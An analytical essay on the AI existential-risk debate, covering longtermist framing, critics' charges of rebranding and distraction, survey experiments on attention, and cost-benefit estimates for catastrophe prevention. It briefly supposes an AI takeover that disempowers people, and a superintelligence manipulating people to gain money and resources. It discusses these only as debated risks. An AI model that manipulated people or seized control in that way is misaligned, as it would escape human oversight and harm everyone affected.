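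Torres concluded that rich people liked longtermism because it excused them from worrying much about poverty or the climate. The essay quotes some passages out of context. Bostrom, for example, wrote that "standard utilitarians" should make existential risk their first four priorities, but Torres left out the restriction to utilitarians and presented the advice as Bostrom's own framework. The essay's arithmetic is accurate, though, and Torres made clear that people should care about future generations as much as present ones, but objected to letting enormous hypothetical populations outweigh everyone now alive.

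The near-term pitch of 2022 doesn't use that arithmetic, so Torres's moral objection doesn't apply to it. But the essay gives a reason to be suspicious of the pitch. It quotes Tallinn as saying that superintelligence would be a danger "in the next 10 or 50 years", so at least one major funder was already combining far-future values with fairly short forecasts in 2021. People like him could later have mentioned only the forecasts without changing their priorities.

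Torres had noticed something similar when some effective altruists wanted the movement to talk more about climate change so that it would not lose credibility or put off recruits. Torres called this marketing. The essay also quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, another critic, who thought some people in the movement were "super-strategic and willing to say whatever will achieve their goals".

The pause letter of March 2023 did not mention future generations, but critics called it longtermist anyway. They included Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on language models that the letter cited. In their reply, quoted in Axbom (2023), they were "not surprised" to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. They associated the Future of Life Institute with a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans",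 colonise space and create trillions of digital people. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that longtermists had created their own problem. Torres said they had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had paid for it, and now "they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly".

These critics judged the institute by its history and backers. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Tallinn was one of its founders. These facts are relevant to who sets priorities, but they are weak evidence about the other signatories, many of whom had no connection with the institute.

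By 2025 critics had turned this into a broader argument about institutions. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. It also describes a fellowship that placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's work on AI policy. The paper calls this a direct channel of influence. The placement shows that the funder had access, but the paper doesn't say what Katz advised or whether Heinrich acted on it.

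The critics mostly implied the accusation of rebranding rather than stating it. They treated the warnings as longtermist whatever words the speakers used, and few discussed the change of vocabulary. Barnes, writing from inside effective altruism, had made the accusation more plainly than most of them.

Gebru and Torres later grouped longtermism with six related outlooks, including effective altruism and transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In a conversation for Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that connecting each influential person to all the separate ideologies had become unmanageable, so they needed a single word. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link between the AGI movement and eugenics. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them,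 although effective altruists often worry about AI without being transhumanists. The acronym also obscures cases like Nanda, who did not really consider himself a longtermist.

Even if the critics who called the new label a rebranding were right that some speakers had reasons they no longer mentioned, that wouldn't show that AGI is far away or that it would be safe.

### The attack on the forecasts

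Some of the criticism was about definitions. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", the level at which the pause letter called on laboratories to stop (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). More broadly, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues doubted in the magazine Noema that anyone could define superintelligence satisfactorily, because success on a set of tasks may not capture everything that people mean by intelligence (*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*). Metaculus had defined its milestones as such a set of tasks.

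Richards and his co-authors accepted forecasts of AI's near future, but thought planning became impractical further ahead because "the unknowns grow exponentially". This argument weakens a forecast for 2052 more than one for 2028. If AGI was five years away, it fell within the period they considered worth forecasting.

Loi and his co-authors object to the numbers themselves. Anyone can estimate the chance of heads by tossing a coin many times, but a survey about human-level AI collects opinions on something that has never happened. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who wrote in a 2024 essay that for existential risk from AI "there is no reference class". A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases whose frequency gives forecasters a starting point. Insurers, for example, can draw on millions of past deaths, but there are no past cases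 of AGI to count.

The July 2022 estimate that AI accounted for 41% of a young man's risk of dying within 30 years combined British mortality data with guesses by Cotra and Carlsmith. It is no more reliable than those guesses, though it looks as exact as the mortality data. Loi and his co-authors point out that Carlsmith described his own estimates as subjective and highly unstable.

AlgorithmWatch also accuses forecasters of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed path whatever people decide. Its position paper cites a 2025 essay in which MacAskill and Moorhouse say that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. AlgorithmWatch replies that governments can promote or prevent AGI, and that people who treat its arrival as given have already excluded the most important choice. This is a reasonable warning, since extending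 a trend line leaves out politics unless the forecaster adds it. It applies poorly to the pause letter, which asked governments to interrupt the trend.

Critics have more often hinted than argued that the forecasters were already worried about AI. The suspicion has some basis. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and Cotra worked for a foundation that funded AI safety and admitted that her friends had pressed her towards shorter timelines. The suspicion is less persuasive against Grace's surveys, which were sent to researchers because they had published at leading venues. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but with the same method, the forecast still moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

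Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems "or their immediate successors" might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the company heads who had signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Since the company heads were not doing this, the three thought most signatories could not really believe the danger was so close.

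It is fair to ask why anyone who calls extinction a near-term risk would keep building AI, but some answers are consistent with that belief. A signatory could believe that the next model was safe and that one five years later might not be. The head of a company could also expect rivals to continue if the company stopped, much as Hinton expected China to continue if America paused. Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for some signatories, but it isn't evidence of how far away the danger is.

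Häggström replies most directly to the charge of speculation. He grants that almost everything in the argument for existential risk is uncertain, but calls it "epistemically reckless" to use this as an excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible. The claim that it is decades away is also a forecast, and it is supported by no more past cases than the claim that it will arrive within ten years.

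Several critics did make such forecasts with little or no support. Richards and his co-authors wrote that an AI would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people, and that such an economy was unlikely "for the foreseeable future". They cited the slow progress of robotics but gave no probability or date. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, placed human extinction by AI in "the very far future" and gave no estimate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* contrasted the harm AI does today with "long-term imagined risks".

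The strength of the CEPS argument depends heavily on when the predicted harm would occur. CEPS objects that longtermists refuse to *discount*, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments routinely discount, partly because a distant effect may never happen. At an illustrative rate of 5% a year, a loss t years away keeps 1/1.05ᵗ of its weight, which is 61% at 10 years, 23% at 30 years and less than a millionth at 300 years. Discounting therefore defeats arguments about the year 30,000 but hardly weakens one about the 2030s.

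By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had offered the kind of reasoned argument for a slow forecast that Häggström had asked for. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt even very useful inventions. A laboratory might build an impressive system years before hospitals or courts reorganise their work around it. The argument is better at explaining why AI's economic effects might be slow than why a dangerous system would have to wait for ordinary customers to adopt it. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, which favours the shorter forecasts of what AI would be able to do but does not settle how fast institutions will change.

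### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. They argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They were answering an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which they quote as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

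Price and Connelly's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which they estimate at one serious accident per 10 million flights. They say nobody has come close to showing that the risk from AI is that low, and that the editors of *Nature* lacked the expertise to rule the risk out.

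The *Challenger* engineers were warning about seals they had designed for a rocket that was about to launch. Price and Connelly acknowledge that the link between AI researchers and a future AGI is much looser. The rule of trusting experts is also unclear when experts disagree. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and his three co-authors belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. They were as qualified as the editors' critics to say what AI might do.

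Richards and his co-authors compare the demand for attention to such tiny risks to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other concern however unlikely it is. They point out that humanity spends little on stopping asteroids, although a large one could kill everyone, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

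This objection is strong against Bostrom's style of argument but weak against Nanda's. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a lifetime doesn't need to assume an infinite loss to take the risk seriously. The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Richards and his co-authors think people would have warning, because an AI would depend on humans for chips, power stations and mines until machines could do all that work, and each step towards automation would give governments a chance to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that these checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed, since it might earn money and get resources by manipulating people. Häggström likewise expects a rogue AI without robots to use persuasion.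 Both replies assume a very capable AI, so checkpoints would be more useful against a system only somewhat more capable than people.

The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Richards and his co-authors say extinction by a superintelligent AI is not impossible and that some research on it should continue. They object to making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price and Connelly do not say how much money or time the risk deserves.

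### Competition for attention

Critics made the charge of distraction more openly than their other charges. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, complained that the pause letter's concern with "hypothetical and long-term risks" drew attention away from the rules and enforcement people needed immediately, as quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

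The critics had specific harms in mind. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. Torres mentioned the Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material for ChatGPT at poverty-level wages. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that describing software as a powerful mind shifts responsibility away from the companies that build it, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

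Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, dismissing the existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she was right, money spent on it was wasted, but most of the argument about distraction would hold even if the danger were real. Richards and his co-authors observe that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time. They also point out that remedies can conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it could also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies monopolise it.

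According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that the extinction warnings were a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Loi and his co-authors explain why talk of extinction might suit those companies. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't, whereas rules on bias or working conditions would cost them money straight away. This motive is plausible for some executives, but it can't explain Hinton's warnings, since he left Google partly to criticise the industry freely. A company that convinced governments its product might kill everyone would also risk much stricter regulation.

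Price and Connelly answered that people can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same case that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a Time magazine article that wanted public discussion to cover present harms too. Loi and his co-authors accept that work on present harms and catastrophic risk could be complementary, but not while longtermists multiply a small probability by countless future lives, because then no present harm can matter as much. That objection doesn't rule out cooperation with safety advocates who don't make that calculation.

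### Tests of the distraction claim

Häggström writes that if the total attention given to the social effects of AI is fixed, AI ethics must lose whatever attention AI safety gains. But Häggström also suggests that warnings about extinction might instead draw more people to the whole subject, and some of them might then take an interest in bias or privacy. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

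Erich Grunewald examined whether concern about existential risk drew attention away from AI ethics after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all made that risk more prominent. His indicators included policy, Google searches and funding for AI ethics organisations. Häggström reports that, on net, attention and resources for AI ethics increased substantially over the rest of the year. This is evidence against the claim that the subject disappeared from view. But ChatGPT was raising interest in every aspect of AI at the same time, so Grunewald's review can't rule out that AI ethics would have gained even more without the warnings about extinction.

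Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from policy. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians were still working on present harms, but they are too few to show how politicians divided their time between those harms and catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

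Experiments avoid the problem with Grunewald's comparison because the researcher decides who hears the warnings. Häggström also describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. Häggström calls the existing evidence preliminary.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi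 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines compared with the control group. The *adjusted p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

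| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
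| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the second experiment, one result did fit the critics' prediction. People who read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the third experiment. The published figures imply that the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely to be real. In every group of that experiment, participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

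Participants in these experiments saw five headlines once and answered immediately, so months of news coverage could have a different effect. They also rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas legislators and foundations have to choose which dangers to spend their limited time and money on. Since the control group read nothing, some of the changes may have come from reading about AI in general rather than about extinction.

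Most critics were talking about regulators, funders and journalists, whom the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, takes Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

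Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported but concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about biased software might spend a budget on removing prejudice from training data, and someone worried about an AI takeover might consider that spending useless.

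## Two meanings of "long-term" and how they were confused

Safety advocates and their critics often misunderstood each other because "long-term" can describe either when a danger strikes or why someone cares about it. The difference came up in 2022 in comments on a forum post, *EA is more than longtermism*, which asked whether effective altruists still cared about anything besides the far future. One AI safety worker feared that the "longtermist" label would make newcomers think the danger was a century or more away, and recommended Alexander's post. A user called Pablo replied that Alexander's post was confused. A threat to humanity's potential can strike soon even though most of that potential is in the distant future, so a longtermist has as much reason as anyone to worry about a catastrophe next year.

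The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar distinction later that year. "Longtermism" can suggest influencing events far in the future, perhaps through convoluted schemes to change something a hundred years from now. It can also mean influencing events, often quite soon, for the sake of their lasting effects. Lifland thought longtermists cared about the lasting effects, but that their name made people think of the schemes. This is why it sounds odd when a self-described longtermist says AGI is coming too soon for anyone to worry much about the climate in a hundred years. Lifland suggested explaining the risks before using the word, and saying plainly that many of them are close.

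In January 2020, before GPT-3, Kristoffersson had tried to fix the vocabulary in *The 'far future' is not just the far future*. He wanted people who worked on existential risk to stop calling it "far future" work unless it would affect almost nothing within the next 50 years. He expected a technological transformation in that period, and most people would live to see much of it. The median age worldwide was 29.6 and life expectancy was 72.2, so the average person had about 40 years left. One reader preferred "long-term" to "far future" because it doesn't rule out benefits that come early, but Kristoffersson thought "long term" was "overloaded with many meanings".

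His 50-year rule deals only with the temporal sense of "long-term". It would stop people from calling an AI catastrophe in 2040 a far-future problem, but two people who followed it could still disagree about whether the catastrophe would be bad mainly for the living or for their descendants.

### Four combinations

The date of an event and the reason for caring about it can combine in four ways.

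| | Concern for people alive today | Concern for future generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Event soon** | An AI takeover in ten years, because it would kill people now alive | The same takeover, because nobody would be born afterwards |
| **Event distant** | A pension system that runs out of money in 2090, when today's five-year-olds are retired | Buried nuclear waste that leaks in 5,000 years, or a policy meant to shape people's values centuries from now |

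The takeover appears twice because it can matter for both reasons, and many people fear it for both. People's priorities also don't follow simply from their moral views. One commenter in the 2022 thread had at one time prioritized ending factory farming for longtermist reasons, and at another time preventing pandemics for the sake of people alive now. By 2022 they ranked AI first whether or not longtermism was true.

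In practice, effective altruists often used "longtermist" as the name for a list of causes. Another commenter sorted the talks at a London conference and counted about four longtermist talks for every three others. The commenter listed a workshop on AI safety as longtermist. They put a talk on climate and energy on the other list, even though today's emissions will affect the climate for centuries, and noted that the talk might belong on neither. The commenter was also unsure where pandemics and nuclear war belonged, and called these "not natural categories".

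The pension example has to fall within the lifetime of people already born. Once an event is more than about 120 years away, nobody alive today will be there, and anyone who worries about it must be worrying about future people. That gives a sound rule:

if the event lies beyond every living person's lifetime, the concern is for future generations

The rule doesn't work in reverse. Someone who expects the event soon may be concerned for the living, for future generations or for both, so some advocates were wrong to infer the concern from the timing. Some critics made the opposite mistake and inferred the timing from a concern for future generations, although someone with that concern may expect the event at any time.

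### The mistake on each side

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that he was "somewhat confused by the branding of longtermism", since most longtermists seemed to expect the danger from AGI very soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied that AI might kill everyone within 50 years, but that on the longtermist argument most of the harm would be the loss of people who would otherwise have lived over the following billions of years. Altman agreed that this was the argument, but asked whether the danger to everyone alive wasn't already a strong enough case. That is a fair question about whether anyone needs longtermism to worry about AI, but the answer doesn't make the name wrong.

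The pseudonym "AISafetyIsNotLongtermist" contains the same mistake, and "AI safety isn't only for longtermists" would have been accurate. The writer's actual view was more careful. In a comment under the July 2022 post, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist granted that AI safety work "seems overwhelmingly sensible from a longtermist perspective". The post was meant to show that the work also made sense from other perspectives, including some that the writer found more motivating.

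Longtermists also have their own reasons to concentrate on near dangers. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two. People understand near dangers better, so they can aim their efforts more accurately. Also, only people alive now can deal with those dangers, while later generations can deal with later ones. Neither reason depends on the interests of people alive today. Alexander pointed out in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that familiar phrases such as "the most important century" imply that the danger is concentrated before about 2100. For someone who reasons this way, a shorter AGI forecast makes AI safety a more urgent longtermist cause.

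Critics made the opposite mistake when they took concern for the distant future as a prediction that the danger was distant. The 2024 CEPS article attacked "the longtermist fear" of superintelligence in its title and put human extinction by AI in "the very far future", although Tallinn had spoken of 10 or 50 years. Longtermists refuse to discount the distant future when they weigh a loss, but that does not affect when they expect the loss to happen.

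The critics' mistake was partly understandable, because researchers had used "long-term" about dates for years and longtermists chose a name that sounds like a claim about dates. Torres avoided the mistake. In Salon (2022), Torres suggested that "potentialism" would be a better, if less catchy, name because the view is ultimately about realising humanity's supposed "longterm potential" in the cosmos. The article also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's objection that looking at current problems in terms of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing". The strength of that objection doesn't depend on how soon AGI is expected.

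The two senses also matter for persuasion. Herd wrote in 2024 that many arguments for AGI safety were "longtermist, or at least long-term", and so wouldn't work on most people. His "at least" suggests that the two are degrees of the same thing. But longtermist arguments fail with people who don't much care about those not yet born, while arguments about an event 40 years away fail with people who don't think that far ahead, even about their own lives. A shorter forecast helps only with the second group.

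### Does "existential risk" avoid the long run?

Alexander and Nanda preferred to talk about existential risk instead of longtermism. A reader of Nanda's post, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, thought it showed that the case for taking existential risk seriously doesn't need longtermism. But Nanda argued from the probability of extinction, whereas Ord defines existential risk more broadly, by the loss of humanity's long-run potential.

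Suppose a war kills 99% of the world's 8 billion people, or 7.92 billion. If the 80 million survivors rebuild, the war was not an existential catastrophe, but it was if they die too. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive would consider extinction about 1% worse than recovery. On Ord's definition, extinction is a different kind of event because it prevents everything that might have come later. An existential catastrophe might also kill nobody. For example, a world government could keep everyone fed and safe while permanently preventing almost all further progress.

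Pablo thought people confused the terms partly because "existential" and "extinction" look alike. A reader of Kristoffersson's post had already warned in 2020 that people might take "x-risk" to mean only extinction. The same reader said "existential risk reduction" need not have longtermist connotations. The reader was right about how the phrase sounds to most people, but that doesn't change its definition.

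A speaker can use the term without being a longtermist. Someone might fear existential catastrophes only because the most likely ones would kill their family, just as a homeowner can fear a magnitude 8 earthquake without caring how geologists measure it. Whether an event falls under the term depends on its long-run effects, but the speaker doesn't have to care about those effects. Anyone who wants to avoid referring to the long run needs another phrase, such as Pablo's suggestion, "imminent risk of human extinction".

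"Extinction risk" and "global catastrophic risk" both work for this purpose because they refer to deaths, regardless of what would have happened afterwards. But neither covers an AI takeover that permanently disempowers people without killing many of them. People alive today could reasonably fear that outcome for their own sake, so "AI takeover" may be the better term when the speaker has it in mind.

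Even "extinction" can be given a long-run meaning. In the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, a footnote to the statement under debate gave the word an unusual definition. A participant complained in the week's *Discussion Thread* that, under this definition, an AI that took over and wiped out biological humans would not count as causing extinction as long as the AI itself continued to exist. The definition makes sense if the question is whether any civilisation will carry on, but it is useless for telling people how likely they are to be killed.

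### What short timelines can refute

If AGI is likely within ten years and the danger comes with it, then the danger is not far away. To the extent that this forecast is reliable, it refutes the "long-term" label in the sense of when the danger would arrive. It has no bearing on the other sense, that the event would matter mostly because of its effects on the distant future.

If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, dying out in 2030 instead of 2080 adds 50 years to the loss, or 0.000005% of the total. The earlier date gives a longtermist less time to act, but it hardly changes how bad they would consider the extinction. The date matters far more for people alive today, because extinction in 2030 would take decades of life from most of them, while extinction in 2130 would come after nearly all of them had died.

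A forecast of early AGI can make the longtermist premise unnecessary without making it false. *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, another forum post, goes further and argues that the far future matters to a moral decision only when considering it would change the decision. The post argues that it would not change the case for abolishing slavery, which was plainly right for the people it freed, or for reducing existential risk, which is important enough for the sake of the next few generations. By this test, calling a policy longtermist adds nothing if people alive today would want it anyway.

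The test is sensible, but existential risk is a poor example. Bostrom's calculation favoured delaying technology for millions of years to gain a little safety, which nobody would choose for their own benefit. Shelters meant to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation are another case, and Lifland's rough cost estimates suggested that ranking AI above other causes might also depend on caring about future people. A shorter forecast may narrow some of these differences without removing them, since people alive today have more to lose from a disaster that is close.

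Refuting the moral claim takes a different kind of argument. A critic could defend a person-affecting view, on which people who never come to exist have lost nothing, or show that nobody can predictably improve the distant future. A commenter under *EA is more than longtermism* called the latter objection the most frequent and intuitive criticism of longtermism they had heard, and complained that the movement's introductory handbook didn't address it.

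Short timelines give longtermists a partial answer to that criticism. Nobody has to foresee the events of 3035 to prevent an extinction in 2035, and extinction is one of the few changes certain to last. But the benefit of preventing it lasts only as long as humanity survives. If another catastrophe would probably destroy civilisation a century later, most of the future that longtermists hoped to save would be lost anyway.

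## Whether the case for priority holds if only people alive today count

Worrying about AI for the sake of people alive today doesn't necessarily justify ranking it above every other cause. Money and careers spent on AI safety could go to fighting malaria or helping farm animals instead, so the choice depends on how much they would reduce the risk from AI, which the 2022 pitches mostly left out. If only people alive today count, the benefit is also limited to some eight billion lives, most of which will be over by 2100 whatever happens with AI.

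### What a government should pay

American agencies already test safety spending by estimating how many deaths a measure would prevent, multiplying by the *value of a statistical life* and comparing the result with the cost. The value comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average.

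Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, first posted in 2023 and later revised, applied this test to AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They took three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is

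1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade if the danger stays constant. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population below 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one this decade therefore comes to about 1%, which they put at ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then proposed a package costing less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They judged that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the total. Each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points, so

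0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives saved in expectation

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything at the start and got nothing until the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if people born later don't count.

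Most of the inputs are cautious. With the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost. But both figures for the cut in risk, 0.1 and 0.5 points, are judgements. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point figure by imagining an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the claim but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious inputs, the package is not worthwhile for living Americans if the true cut is below about 0.08 points.

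AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion, or 3%, of the package of about $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley list, although AI accounts for more than half of the danger on Ord's figures. Someone could therefore support the whole package for the sake of the vaccines. At the same rates, the $10 billion would be worth spending on AI if it lowered the decade's risk by 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. That seems a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether such spending would achieve it.

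Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for policies that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for refuges and other projects that do little for people alive now.

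Ord replied that this narrows the reasons for concern too far. Many moral views hold that it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity for good. A conservative who values an unbroken chain of some 10,000 generations has a reason for concern that the analysis leaves out and that doesn't depend on counting trillions of descendants. Valuing people equally whenever they live doesn't require huge sacrifices any more than valuing them equally wherever they live does. Ord suggested aiming to spend perhaps 1% of world output on existential risk in the long run. The package would cost about 0.2% of America's output each year.

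Shulman and Thornley replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, the one about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They accepted that other arguments did not demand so much, but they worried that a government can't use those arguments to work out how far a billion dollars must lower the risk to be worth spending. This is a fair practical point about what officials can calculate, but it doesn't show that Ord's other reasons are bad.

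### What the next dollar buys

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible needs to look beyond the American government's test and compare the package with other ways of saving lives. Worldwide, cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. If the package costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of the cut. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that programs such as handing out mosquito nets could save a life for about $4,500. By these estimates, the package costs about 4 to 18 times as much per life as those programs, though it still compares very well with American road safety spending.

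Eli Lifland had asked this harder question in August 2022, in response to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. He was suspicious of how conveniently AI safety came out on top whether or not future people mattered, so he tried leaving them out. For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, took the 1% as a share of the existing risk, and used Ord's figure of 10% for that risk:

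$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life

He set this beside similar estimates for other causes.

| Use of money | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemics that threaten extinction | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Mosquito nets and similar health programmes | $4,500 |

AI ranks first on these figures, but Lifland thought they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and he treated the causes as roughly equal. He concluded that ranking AI clearly above the others might require caring about future people.

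The estimate for mosquito nets is based on years of work, while the one for AI depends on a guess about *tractability*, or how much of the problem a given effort would solve. If $3 billion removed only a twelfth of 1% of the risk, AI safety would cost as much per life as the nets. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Beckstead in 2013, thought the opportunities donors could fund were substantially less effective than the 80,000 Hours estimate implied. Lifland was also a little more pessimistic than that estimate. He had seen much more optimistic estimates from people who worked on AI risk, but distrusted them because people who believe the work can succeed are more likely to take it up and to need that belief to stay motivated.

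A commenter who wrote for 80,000 Hours argued that returns would diminish. He expected the first billion dollars spent on existential risk to achieve a great deal, but thought tens of billions would follow over the next few decades, and that a donation made then might do only a tenth or a hundredth as much. A tenfold drop would raise Lifland's figure to $3,750, still slightly cheaper than the nets, and a hundredfold drop would raise it to $37,500. The commenter concluded that someone who cared only about the present could well prefer the nets. He thought that putting existential risk first meant valuing future generations at perhaps 10 to 100 times the present one. That is far less than strong longtermism requires, and he thought common-sense ethics already gave future generations some weight.

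The comparison with animals is even less reliable. Lifland got $450 by assuming that animal charities were about ten times as effective as GiveWell's. Some readers thought the true advantage was hundreds or thousands of times larger, depending on how much a chicken's suffering matters. But strictly counting only existing beings would remove most of the benefit, because farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and a farm that gives up cages usually does so with its next flock.

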